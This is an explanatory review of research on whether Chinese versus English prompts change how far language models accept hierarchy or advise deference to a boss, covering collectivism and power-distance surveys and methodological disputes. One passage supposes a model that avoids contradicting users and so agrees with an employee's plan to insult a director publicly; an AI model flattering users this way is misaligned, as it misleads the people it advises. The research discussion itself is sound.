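# Does prompt language change how far AI models defer to authority? Chinese and English compared

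## What counts as deference in advice about a superior?

Deference means giving weight to a superior's wishes or judgement because of that person's position. An AI model shows deference when its advice steers the user towards giving them that weight. The same model can answer the same question differently in Chinese and in English. Some researchers find the Chinese answers more group-minded and more accepting of hierarchy, but other results conflict with theirs, and some reverse from one model to the next. Differences between the languages matter most when the question concerns a superior, because an employee who asks whether to challenge a boss may act on the reply.

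In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared American and Chinese models. They asked the models to imagine having recently joined a company and noticing a problem in the plan for the coming year while a senior leader with long experience presents it at a meeting. They then asked whether the models would say anything.

GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, answered in English that it would raise the issue. It would consider doing so privately, with respect and diplomacy, and would offer a solution while keeping "a stance of learning". The reason it gave was that a different perspective might prevent problems. Ernie 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered in Chinese that it would also raise the issue, at a suitable moment, respectfully and professionally. It supplied a script in which the employee addresses the leader by title, mentions an idea to ask about, and then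 asks whether certain factors call for a change of strategy. According to Ernie, this wording expresses the employee's view and gives the leader face.

Face is a person's public standing. Open contradiction can damage it, and tactful wording can protect it.

### Substance and manner

Advice about objecting to a superior involves both substance (whether to raise the objection at all) and manner (how, where and in what words to raise it). The two answers agree on substance, as both advise speaking up. Karinshak and colleagues present them as an example of similarity for that reason, and take the willingness to approach the leader as a sign of low acceptance of hierarchy.

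The wording gives only weak support for calling the Chinese answer more deferential in manner, even though it mentions face. The verb in Ernie's script, *qingjiao*, is a polite way of asking someone for instruction, so it casts the employee as a learner, but GPT-4's "stance of learning" does the same. GPT-4 also suggests a private conversation, which probably protects the leader's standing at least as well as a courteous question would, while Ernie's answer doesn't specify a place. Most of what Ernie adds is an explicit reason for being tactful.

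An objection can still fail because of how it is delivered. An employee who waits for the right moment until the company has adopted the plan has not objected in any useful sense, and neither has one who phrases the doubt so softly that nobody notices it. A reasonable test is whether the leader would learn what the problem is in time to act on it. Both answers pass this test, at least as written.

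The leader is experienced and the employee is new, so the employee has reason to think the leader may know better. Deference here means yielding to the leader's title, not to their experience. If either model had advised silence, its answer alone would not have shown whether it was yielding to experience or to title.

Larger studies run into the same difficulty of separating substance from manner. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 of them about work, in English and in twelve translations. In one task the model had to pick one of three courses:

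- confrontation, which meant addressing the issue directly with the other person or with an authority figure;
- redirection, which covered mediation, compromise, reframing the issue or using another channel;
- disengagement, which meant pausing, withdrawing or cutting down contact.

Confrontation fell from 34.1% of choices in English to 28.8% when the models received the questions in the other languages. Redirection rose from 52.0% to 57.6%, while disengagement, the option closest to keeping quiet, barely changed (13.9% to 13.5%). The drop in confrontation may not mean that the advice became more timid, because redirection includes both raising the objection another way, such as through a mediator, and only learning to see the matter differently. The figures also average over twelve languages, including Chinese, and over conflicts with spouses and friends, so they cannot isolate the effect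 of Chinese or show how the models advise people about bosses.

### Language, model and training

The GPT-4 and Ernie answers differ in both prompt language and model origin. Prompt language is the human language of the text a user sends to a model, regardless of the user's nationality or location. Model origin is the country of the organisation that built the model.

Both could matter because of how developers build these models. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, where it picks up grammar, facts and patterns in how people write about bosses. Those patterns may differ between Chinese and English sources. Karinshak and colleagues describe the training text of most American models as English, and that of most Chinese models as a mixture of Chinese, English and computer code. In post-training, the developer then turns this raw text predictor into an assistant, for example by showing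 it good answers and rewarding replies that human or automated raters prefer. Developers in different countries may reward different things. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher has to ask the same model the same question in both languages.

It is easier to keep the prompt in English and add a country label or a persona prompt than to change the language, but the effect may not be the same. A country label explicitly states where the user lives, works or comes from, and a persona prompt tells the model to answer as a given kind of person. When Won and Hu kept the question in English and told the model that it was a native speaker of another language, it chose confrontation 32.3% of the time, closer to the English figure than to the 28.8% they got when they asked in the other languages.

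### Group-minded without being obedient

Much of the research uses terms from the study of national cultures. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* describes individualism as the extent to which people feel independent, as opposed to interdependent members of larger wholes. A person or an answer has an interdependent orientation if group goals and relationships come first, and an independent orientation if individual goals do.

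Power distance is a separate idea. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, uses the term for the extent to which less powerful members of organisations and institutions accept and expect that power is distributed unequally. The definition combines acceptance with expectation, but many employees expect their boss to overrule them without accepting it.

A person can be group-minded without being obedient, but Hofstede's account of collectivism makes the two easy to confuse, because to him it means that one "knows one's place" in life. *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism* (Triandis and Gelfand, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of collectivism. Horizontal collectivists, for example in an Israeli kibbutz, see themselves as similar to others, stress common goals and depend on one another, but they "do not submit easily to authority". Vertical collectivists,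 for example in traditional communal societies with strong leaders, also put the group first, but they submit to its authorities even when they find the demands extremely distasteful.

If the new employee is a horizontal collectivist, they might speak up out of loyalty to the group, since a flawed plan will hurt everyone who has to carry it out. A vertical collectivist could stay quiet out of the same loyalty.

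Horizontal and vertical collectivism are distinct but related, and attitude statements separate them poorly. Triandis and Gelfand found the expected clusters of answers among 326 students in South Korea. But among 127 students in Illinois, those who agreed with horizontal statements also tended to agree with vertical ones (a correlation of .50, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation vanished (−.01) when the students instead chose between courses of action in everyday scenarios, though part of that drop comes from the method, because picking one answer rules out the rest.

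The vertical statements are also a rather indirect measure of deference at work. None of the four that best identified vertical collectivism in Korea mentions a boss. Three are about family duty and unity, and the fourth is about respecting decisions made by one's groups.

The two can differ sharply in language models. In *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, Tang, Zeng and Dong (2025) gave several models a 32-statement questionnaire of this kind, which scored each type of collectivism out of 40, with 24 as neutral.

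| Model | Horizontal collectivism (of 40) | Vertical collectivism (of 40) | Collectivism overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 39 | 29 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 21 | 29 | 62.5 |

The American model has a much higher overall collectivism score, but the two models score the same on the vertical statements, so the overall score doesn't show that the American model is more obedient. Similarly, if one model scored higher in Chinese than in English, the whole increase could come from statements about harmony and cooperation among equals, with no change on the statements about duty and authority.

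### Four measurements that are easy to confuse

Even a study that asks directly about superiors may be measuring something other than advice. Researchers have collected at least four kinds of answer:

- *The model's description of what people do.* *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) includes the survey question of how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, on a scale from never to always.
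- *The model's answers to value questionnaires.* The same survey asks how far the model agrees that one can be a good manager without a precise answer to every question a subordinate may raise.
- *The model's advice to a user.* In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a user is certain that a manager's decision will do real harm. The user's workplace treats open objection as disrespect, colleagues recommend silence, and the user asks what to do.
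- *The model's own readiness to contradict the user.* Here the user makes a mistaken claim or proposes a bad plan, and the researcher records whether the model objects.

A model that says subordinates are "usually" afraid to contradict the boss may be accurately describing many workplaces, not endorsing deference. The GLOBE project, a survey of more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures, separated description from preference by scoring each society both "as is" and as it "should be". GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* reports that power distance came out as universally undesirable. People can therefore report a good deal of hierarchy around them while wishing for less, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce the report, the wish or both.

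A model's stated values are a weak guide to the advice it gives. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values. They then had the models choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between the values a model stated and the values its choices expressed averaged only 0.32. People show a gap too, since the correlation was 0.41 for the 47 Americans who did the same exercise. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found similar gaps between what models state and what they choose.

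Huang and colleagues also gave the questionnaire in Chinese, and every model's value profile was nearly the same as in English (correlations of 0.954 and above). But they ran the advice situations only in English, so their results don't show whether advice changes with language. Because the link between values and choices is weak, a model could express identical values in both languages and still recommend different things.

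A model's deference to the user can conflict with deference to the user's boss. Suppose an employee writes, "I'm going to tell my director in front of everyone that her plan is nonsense. Good idea, right?" A model that avoids contradicting its users will agree, and so encourage the employee to defy the director openly. A model more willing to disagree might suggest a private talk first. It would therefore be a mistake to count the first model's agreement with the employee as a sign of general obedience.

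The senior-leader case does not fit neatly into any of the four. The model has to describe what it would do in the employee's place, and nobody in the case is asking for help. Treating the replies as advice assumes that a model would recommend to others what it says it would do itself. That may often be true, but a model could also describe itself as braver than it would advise a nervous new employee to be.

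For users, the advice matters most. Suppose two new employees in the same office spot the same flaw in their leader's plan, and one asks a chatbot for advice in Chinese while the other asks in English. If it advises both to speak up but suggests different wording, the difference may only be a matter of politeness, particularly if they will talk to the leader in different languages. If it advises one to speak up and the other to keep quiet, the language of the question has changed the substance of the advice. A defender of the chatbot could reply that it had not been told the two shared an office, and that language was an uncertain clue to the kind of workplace each was in. Should two people with the same problem get different advice because they typed in different languages, and does the answer change once both have said where they work?

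## Does a model become more group-minded when asked in Chinese?

The best-known evidence that language alone can change a model's answers comes from Lu, Song and Zhang's *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They gave two models the same psychological tests in Chinese and English, and both gave more interdependent (group-minded) answers in Chinese. A few months later, Sun and Wang's *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) reported that language made no consistent difference to eight newer models' answers. Sun and Wang mostly tested something other than group-mindedness, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

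### The original experiments

Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 (ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205). They ran each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. These details come from Dolan (2026), *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, an article for which two of the researchers answered questions.

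Four of the measures dealt with social orientation, which runs from independent to interdependent. For three of them, the models rated statements from collectivism questionnaires. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* includes two of these statements, "I respect decisions made by my group" and one saying that people should stay loyal to their group in hard times. For the fourth, the models saw pairs of circles, from completely separate to almost completely overlapping, and picked the pair that best represented a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues. Both models chose more overlap in Chinese than in English, and their questionnaire answers also shifted toward interdependence.

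The other three measures dealt with cognitive style. Psychologists call a style analytic if it concentrates on separate objects and formal logic, and holistic if it gives more weight to context and relationships. The models did three things:

- They read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances explained it. In Chinese they gave more weight to circumstances.
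- They judged arguments with valid logic and absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they come from plants and everything that comes from plants is healthy. In Chinese they were more likely to reject the argument.
- They estimated the chance of surprising changes, for example that two kindergarteners who fight will become lovers as adults. In Chinese they gave higher probabilities.

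Chinese answers also said "it depends" more often, and more often gave a range where the question called for a single number.

Lu and colleagues then asked GPT whether an insurance company should use a slogan about the customer's own peace of mind or one about the family's future. GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. This is the only part of the study in which the model recommended a course of action to somebody. But a company that asks in Chinese is probably selling to Chinese speakers, so GPT may have reasonably chosen the slogan those customers were likely to prefer. An employee who wants to object to a plan is asking about their own conduct, and it's much less clear what the language of the question should imply for the advice.

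Finally, Lu and colleagues kept the questions in English and added a persona prompt: "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and holistic, and came close to those the models normally gave in Chinese. They call this analysis exploratory. It suggests that GPT could produce either kind of answer in English, and that the language of the prompt only changed which one it gave by default.

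The advice experiment by Won and Hu showed that a persona prompt isn't always a good substitute for prompting in the language itself. But the two methods differed less for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for several European languages, at least in how concrete the advice was and how much it addressed other people's feelings. Lu and colleagues may therefore have picked a language for which the substitute works fairly well.

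### Group loyalty and the boss

Of the two published statements, the one about respecting the group's decisions comes closer to describing hierarchy. But it could apply to a group of equals that votes as well as to one in which the boss decides everything, so stronger agreement in Chinese could reflect either vertical or horizontal collectivism. The statement about staying with the group concerns loyalty and doesn't mention authority. The circles measure closeness, and an employee can feel close to colleagues while often contradicting the manager.

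One example in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) is close to the question of deference. In a group meeting, a person with an interdependent orientation might hold back an opinion to avoid disrupting the group's harmony. This situation is much like that of the new employee who spots a flaw in a senior leader's plan. But the example describes how psychologists expect people to behave, and Lu and colleagues did not test their models in such a meeting. Karinshak and colleagues gave a later version of ERNIE a similar scenario, and it answered in Chinese that it would speak up.

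Lu and colleagues could have asked about hierarchy directly. Judging by the references that Sun and Wang give, one of the three questionnaires comes from an instrument that covers five of Hofstede's dimensions, including power distance, but Lu and colleagues used only the part on collectivism. So even if all the paper's results are correct, they show a shift towards the group but not who would have authority within it.

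### What a hundred runs can show

All 200 answers for each measure came from one model. A pattern across 100 people is evidence about the population they come from, because each person has a different upbringing and temperament, but 100 runs of one model only show how that model varies from run to run.

According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. At that setting a model almost always picks the most probable next word, so many of the runs were probably nearly identical.

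By repeating their questions, Lu and colleagues ruled out one odd answer as the cause of the gap between the languages. Repetition cannot show that other statements or other models would produce the same gap. Sun and Wang count between 4 and 12 items per task in the original study, so the evidence comes from a few dozen questions put to two models.

It also affects how to read the size of the effects. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that these were "medium to large" by the standards of behavioural science. The usual measure in that field is Cohen's *d*:

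*d* = (average in one language − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard deviation in a study of people reflects how much people differ, but in repeated runs it reflects how much one model's answers vary. That variation can be close to zero, and dividing by such a small number makes almost any gap look large.

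*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (Jia, Lam and Wang, 2026) reports an extreme case of a model answering differently in Chinese and English. Jia and colleagues described a friend with signs of mild depression to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and asked how depressed the friend was on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek answered 40 in all 200 of its Chinese runs, and averaged 62.87 in English. The paper gives a *d* of 76.90 for this gap, but its reported averages and standard deviation imply a *d* of about 9, which would still be absurd in a study of people. ChatGPT-4o averaged 68.22 in English and 66.70 in Chinese, a gap of only 1.5 points that was also highly significant.

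The raw gap is more informative here than *d* or the significance test. A 23-point gap might well change how a friend is treated, but a 1.5-point gap almost certainly wouldn't. The label "medium to large" doesn't show which of these the shifts in Lu and colleagues' study are closer to.

### Eight newer models

Sun and Wang tested whether the pattern held beyond two models and a few items. They wrote new items and gave them in Chinese and English to four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). They set the models' temperature to zero and required them to explain every answer.

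| What the models judged | Items per language | Average gap (Chinese minus English) | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely a situation is to improve, from 0 to 1 | 60 | +0.005 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
| Whether personality or circumstances explain someone's behaviour, from 1 to 7 | 30 | +0.023 | Qwen +0.567, GPT −0.183, ERNIE −0.175 |
| Whether to accept the conclusion of an argument, yes or no | 30 | 0.000 | None |
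| How likely a prediction about a relationship is, from 1 to 7 | 30 | −0.004 | GPT +0.23, Kimi −0.30 |

None of the four average gaps was significant. In the first experiment, Sun and Wang also tested adding a remark that people often grow and change. The remark raised the ratings by 0.165, about thirty times as much as switching the language did.

They also tried the circles, but with only four items, which is too few for a statistical test. Only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages, which matches the original finding for that model.

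They also criticize Lu and colleagues' methods. They object to giving a model a test that assumes a self-concept, since they say a model has none. They note that many of the questionnaire items are public and so may have been in the models' training data. They also complain that Lu and colleagues released neither their items nor their prompts, which made an exact replication impossible.

*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique. The editors said it did not clarify the original study further or "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions to the extent we look for". Sun and Wang released the paper themselves and printed this reply in a footnote. The refusal is weak evidence for or against the critique, because editors can reject a critique that they think is wrong or one that is right about something too minor to print, and the quoted sentence fits both reasons.

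### How far the critique succeeds

Sun and Wang present their first experiment as a replacement for the three collectivism questionnaires. A typical item describes two people in conflict and has the model judge how likely their relationship is to improve. This is much closer to the original task about fighting kindergarteners, which measured expectations of change, and it doesn't test whether the group should come before the individual. The four circle items are therefore their only real test of group-mindedness, and ERNIE did shift on those.

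They can fairly blame the unreleased materials for part of this. But they also say many of the questionnaire items are publicly available, and if so, they could have given those items to all eight models.

The second experiment has a different problem because Sun and Wang told the models, in both languages, to answer as an "average Chinese person". If Lu and colleagues are right about persona prompts, this would make the English answers more like the Chinese ones and hide the gap the experiment was meant to detect.

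The results from Jia and colleagues complicate that objection because language still mattered when they used personas. They asked how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist to the friend, on a scale from 0 to 100. When DeepSeek answered as someone from China, its rating was 31 points lower in Chinese than in English. With an American persona, the gap was about 17 points. So a Chinese persona doesn't always cancel the effect of language. Still, an experiment with personas can't show what the models would do without them.

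The example prompt that Sun and Wang print tells the model to rely only on the scenario, to make no assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background, and to choose the neutral rating where information is missing. But Lu and colleagues were studying what a model assumes when it is told nothing about culture, and a model that follows Sun and Wang's instructions will assume as little as it can. If Sun and Wang used this wording throughout, it could account for much of the missing effect.

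By comparison, the demand for reasons probably matters less than it seems. Sun and Wang hoped that it would make the models more deliberate. In their example, however, the score comes before the reason, and a model writes its answer in order, so the reason arrives too late to shape the score. (A model that works through the problem before it starts to answer would be an exception.)

It is also hard to tell what the third experiment measured. The design description mentions arguments that fit or don't fit collectivist values, but the results compare knowledge questions with reasoning questions.

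For these reasons, the study is a weak test of the original claim about groups. It is a better test of the wider claim that Chinese prompts make models in general more holistic. In the three experiments that used ratings, Sun and Wang checked each of the eight models for a language gap, which makes 24 tests. Chance alone should produce about one significant result at the usual threshold, and they found seven, so language probably affected some of these models. But ratings were higher in Chinese in four of the seven cases and lower in three, and GPT-4.1's ratings fell in one experiment and rose in another. A common cultural tendency should have produced a more consistent pattern.

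The averages hide differences between models. In the second experiment, Qwen's score moved by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, while GPT's and ERNIE's moved slightly the other way. Sun and Wang report a single score per language and do not explain whether a higher score means more weight on circumstances or on personality, so it is unclear whether Qwen's moved as Lu and colleagues would predict. Their count of affected models also depends on the threshold for significance. In the fourth experiment, Gemini's and GPT's ratings both rose by 0.23 in Chinese, but only GPT's rise counted as significant.

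Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In January 2026, Zhang and Lu told Dolan, without mentioning the critique, that they don't think a model possesses culture as people do, and that readers should be careful about generalising from two specific models. Sun and Wang accept the patterns in the original data but object to the interpretation. Both sides agree that GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 answered differently in the two languages, and neither thinks this reveals a cultural identity inside the model. The remaining dispute is over how many other models behave the same way, and on which questions.

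Lu still seems to expect such tendencies to be widespread. In a remark to *Slate* that appears on the MIT Sloan faculty page *Jackson G. Lu*, Lu doubted that anyone could remove every cultural tendency from a model, because language and culture are so closely connected.

### Later experiments

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, which belong to the same two model families. They used Lu and colleagues' method for choosing a sample size and collected 100 answers per condition, but set the temperature to 1, which lets the answers vary. They left out the collectivism questionnaires.

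In one of their tasks, an employee keeps arriving late at the office, and the model rates ten possible reasons on a seven-point scale. Averaged over the two models, Chinese prompts raised the ratings for collective explanations from 2.93 to 3.05 and lowered those for individual explanations from 4.74 to 4.68. Both shifts are in the direction Lu and colleagues found, but they are tiny. The second came only from ERNIE, which rated individual explanations 4.84 in English and 4.66 in Chinese, while GPT-4o showed no significant change.

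In another task, the models had to pick the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. Seagull and sky go together by relationship, and seagull and dog by category. Psychologists have found relational pairing more common among East Asians, so the theory predicts more of it when the prompt is in Chinese. GPT-4o, an American model, matched that prediction, scoring 8.90 for relational pairing in Chinese and 7.30 in English. ERNIE, a Chinese model, moved the opposite way by nearly as much, scoring 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The average score was almost the same in both languages (7.10 in Chinese, 7.04 in English) because these shifts nearly cancelled out.

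The results about emotions also fit the theory poorly. Chinese people usually rate calm feelings as more desirable than Americans do, but the models rated both calm and excitement higher in English. When prompted in English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the top rating in every run, even at temperature 1. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant. Changing the prompt language altered the models' answers but did not make them more like those of people who speak that language.

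*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) found a much more regular pattern. Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B published questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness, asking each item 100 times in each language. On a scale about the shame of seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, and Qwen averaged 2.41 and 2.20. Nearly all the other scales shifted in the same direction in both models. The main exception was Qwen's score on how the public treats people with mental illness, which averaged 3.30 in both languages. The overall pattern held when they raised the temperature to 1.

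Stigma differs from group-mindedness, so this finding can't confirm the collectivism result, but it makes it hard to argue that language has a negligible effect on newer models in general. Published questionnaire items may bring out differences between the languages that new scenarios do not, perhaps because the models' training data included information on how Chinese and American people answer those items. A tendency to agree with more statements in Chinese could also raise some questionnaire scores, though it wouldn't explain why GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 chose more overlap between the circles.

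Xu and Hu also tested the models' decisions and found a smaller effect. They asked the models to identify stigmatising remarks in conversations between a user and a chatbot. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of them in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Its overall accuracy was about two percentage points lower in Chinese, and Qwen's was nearly five points lower.

None of these later researchers gave the original collectivism statements to newer models in both languages. The finding that models become more group-minded in Chinese has therefore not been directly retested, and it still depends on the two old versions that Lu and colleagues used.

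The strongest sign that prompt language can change a model's advice comes from Jia and colleagues, though their scenario doesn't involve groups or bosses. ChatGPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81 out of 100 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek rated its likelihood at 70 and 46. These gaps of 9 and 24 points are large enough to matter, and they go in the same direction in an American and a Chinese model. But both come from one short description of one friend, which Jia and colleagues warn can't represent mental health advice as a whole. It is even weaker evidence of what the models would tell an employee who disagrees with a manager.

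## Do surveys show more acceptance of hierarchy in Chinese, or in Chinese-made models?

Lu and colleagues did not ask their models about power distance, so their result doesn't show how the models view bosses. Other researchers have surveyed models about superiors and authority, but their results conflict. Some models score much higher on acceptance of hierarchy in Chinese than in English, and others score much lower. In two studies, Chinese-made models appeared more accepting of hierarchy than American-made ones. But in one, the gap nearly disappeared when the models wrote short answers instead of giving ratings, and in the other, the researchers compared only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed.

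### The power distance index

The most direct test is *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (December 2025), in which James Luther and Donald Brown gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to six models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and V3.1). They ran the survey in English and in simplified Chinese, and in each language they prompted the models to answer as "an average person", as an average person from the United States, and as an average person from China. They repeated the survey 20 times per model in each of these six conditions.

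Four of the 24 questions determine the power distance index (PDI):

| Question | What it is about | Answers run from 1 to 5 | Effect of a one-point higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | How important it is, in an ideal job, to have a boss you can respect | Utmost importance to little or none | −35 |
| 7 | How important it is, in an ideal job, that your boss consults you on decisions about your work | Utmost importance to little or none | +35 |
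| 20 | How often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (or students their teacher) | Never to always | +25 |
| 23 | Whether organisations should avoid, at all cost, giving some subordinates two bosses | Strongly agree to strongly disagree | −25 |

The formula is

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + 15

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on. A model scores higher if it puts less importance on being consulted or more on having a boss it can respect. It also scores higher if it thinks subordinates are afraid more often, or if it objects more strongly to having two bosses.

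Suppose a model's average answer is 2 on questions 2 and 7, and 3 on questions 20 and 23. Both brackets are zero, so the index is 15. If the model rates being consulted "of moderate importance" (3) instead of "very important" (2) in the other language, and changes nothing else, the index becomes 35(3 − 2) + 25(3 − 3) + 15 = 50. That one-step change in one answer raises the index by 35 points, nearly as much as the 40-point gap between Hofstede's scores for people in the United States (40) and China (80).

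The 15 at the end is a constant Luther and Brown chose to make their results run from 0 to 100. A score of 0 is therefore the lowest in the 36 conditions they tested, not a complete rejection of hierarchy. The constant cancels out in comparisons of the same model in two languages, but it affects how close a model seems to the people of a particular country.

### Three models rise and three fall

These are the scores when the models answered as an average person, with no country named:

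| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.25 | 93.0 | +81.75 |
| GPT-4o | 36.75 | 65.25 | +28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 39.5 | +7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 10.75 | −11.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.0 | 30.25 | −12.75 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 0.0 | −57.5 |

GPT-4.1 was far more accepting of hierarchy in Chinese than in English, but GPT-4, from the same company, was less accepting. A study of only one model could therefore have reached either conclusion. The average over all six models is only 6 points higher in Chinese, rising from 34 to 40, which corresponds to about a sixth of a step on question 7.

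So on this survey, models do not generally accept more hierarchy in Chinese, though GPT-4.1 does. One model's result does not reliably predict even its successor's. GPT-4.1's acceptance is far higher in Chinese than in English, while GPT-5's is slightly lower, and the two DeepSeek models also moved in opposite directions.

The same survey also measures individualism, so it can be used to check whether group-mindedness and acceptance of hierarchy rise together. If Chinese prompts increased both, individualism should fall as power distance rises. Only GPT-4.1 followed that pattern, with individualism dropping from 78 to 51.75. GPT-4o became more accepting of hierarchy in Chinese but also much more individualist (60.5 to 93.75), and DeepSeek-V3 changed in the same directions by smaller amounts. The other three models, including GPT-4, became less individualist and less accepting of hierarchy.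 Lu and colleagues had found a version of GPT-4 to be more group-minded in Chinese. Luther and Brown's results for GPT-4 weakly support that (individualism fell from 51.75 to 43), but its power distance score fell sharply.

### How much weight the index can carry

Luther and Brown give one index per condition, without a margin of error. A rough one is easy to work out. If the answers to each question vary from survey to survey with a standard deviation of σ, and the four questions vary independently, the gap between two languages has a standard error of

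√[2 × (35² + 35² + 25² + 25²) ÷ 20] × σ ≈ 19σ

If σ is one point, a gap must exceed about 38 index points to stand out from chance, and only GPT-4.1's rise and GPT-4's fall are that large. If σ is half a point, the threshold drops to about 19, and GPT-4o's rise also exceeds it. The other three changes could be noise in either case. The two largest changes are probably real, but they go in opposite directions.

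Luther and Brown set the temperature very high, at 2, so that answers would vary as much as opinions do within a country, but this didn't always work. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance, another of Hofstede's dimensions, in all six conditions, so it probably gave nearly the same answers to those questions every time. As with Lu and colleagues' 100 runs, repeating the survey doesn't turn one model into a sample of different people. Luther and Brown also point out that a sample of 20 is the minimum Hofstede recommends and far smaller than the number of people surveyed in each country.

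It is also unclear which of the four answers changed, because Luther and Brown report only the totals. A large change in a total could come from a single question. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) uses the same survey to compare models' answers for different countries, and attributes most of the difference on each dimension to one or two questions. On 10 of the 24 questions, the average answers stayed within about one point of each other across every combination of model and country.

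This matters because the questions differ so much. Only question 20 is about contradicting a boss, and it calls for a description of workplaces, not advice. A model could also score higher because its answers treat having two bosses as confusing, as many people with no special respect for authority would.

The translation may also have raised the Chinese scores. Question 7 is about decisions "involving your work" in English, but about work decisions in general in Chinese. An employee could reasonably care less about having a say in general work decisions, and caring one step less on the answer scale would add 35 points to the Chinese score. All six models read the same translation, so it can't explain why some scores rose and others fell, but it may have made the rises larger and the falls smaller.

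Finally, even the condition that named no country was a role-play, because the model had to answer as an average person. Someone filling in a survey in simplified Chinese most likely comes from China. A model that makes this inference would imitate a typical Chinese respondent, and a higher score would then reflect that guess about the respondent. Luther and Brown count GPT-4.1's Chinese answers as a success, because they were the only answers in the study that closely matched the Chinese public on all six dimensions.

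Earlier tests with Hofstede's questions were no more consistent. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different values in Chinese and English. They also found that values differed more between sizes of the same model than between different models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found GPT-4 unusually good at adapting to culture, particularly in Chinese settings. But Luther and Brown found that GPT-4 came closer to the Chinese public when it answered in English than when it answered in Chinese. These results may conflict because the studies used different versions of GPT-4 or because their samples were small. Luther and Brown note that both earlier studies used fewer than the 20 surveys Hofstede asks for.

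### Respect for authority as a moral value

Psychologists also measure attitudes to hierarchy with questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. The theory sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, loyalty and authority, and holds that people differ in how much each matters to them. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the 36 statements of one such questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times in each language. The models rated how well each statement described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

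Six of the statements measure authority, and none of them is about work. They concern cherishing traditional values, the role of traditions in keeping society orderly, obeying parents, learning from elders, teaching children to respect authority, and having a strong leader.

| Model | Authority in English | Authority in Chinese | Change in authority | Average change in the other five foundations |
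|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.68 | 3.35 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.80 | 3.51 | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.94 | 2.30 | −1.64 | −1.23 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.95 | 2.93 | −0.02 | −0.19 |

Contrary to the stereotype, all four models endorsed authority less in Chinese than in English. The difference was negligible for Mistral NeMo but very large for Llama.

But the last column, calculated from Aksoy's averages, makes this harder to interpret. In Chinese, three of the four models gave lower ratings on every foundation, including care. GPT-3.5's care score fell by 0.91, nearly three times as much as its authority score. The model is probably more reluctant in Chinese to call any statement an excellent description of itself, rather than less concerned about suffering. If so, authority should be compared with the other values, and it fell less than they did in every model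 except Llama. That would mean three of the four models gave authority slightly more priority in Chinese, even though they endorsed it less.

Neither reading is clearly right. The raw scores are better if the models use the scale the same way in both languages; otherwise, the relative scores are. Either way, Aksoy tested no Chinese-made models, and the four models she tested are small or old by current standards.

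The newer *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Its results, from an older moral-foundations questionnaire, conflict with Aksoy's. The models rated authority and loyalty low compared with care when they answered in English, but rated all five foundations fairly high in Chinese. Farid and colleagues put little weight on this result because models' direct answers to psychological questionnaires can be unreliable.

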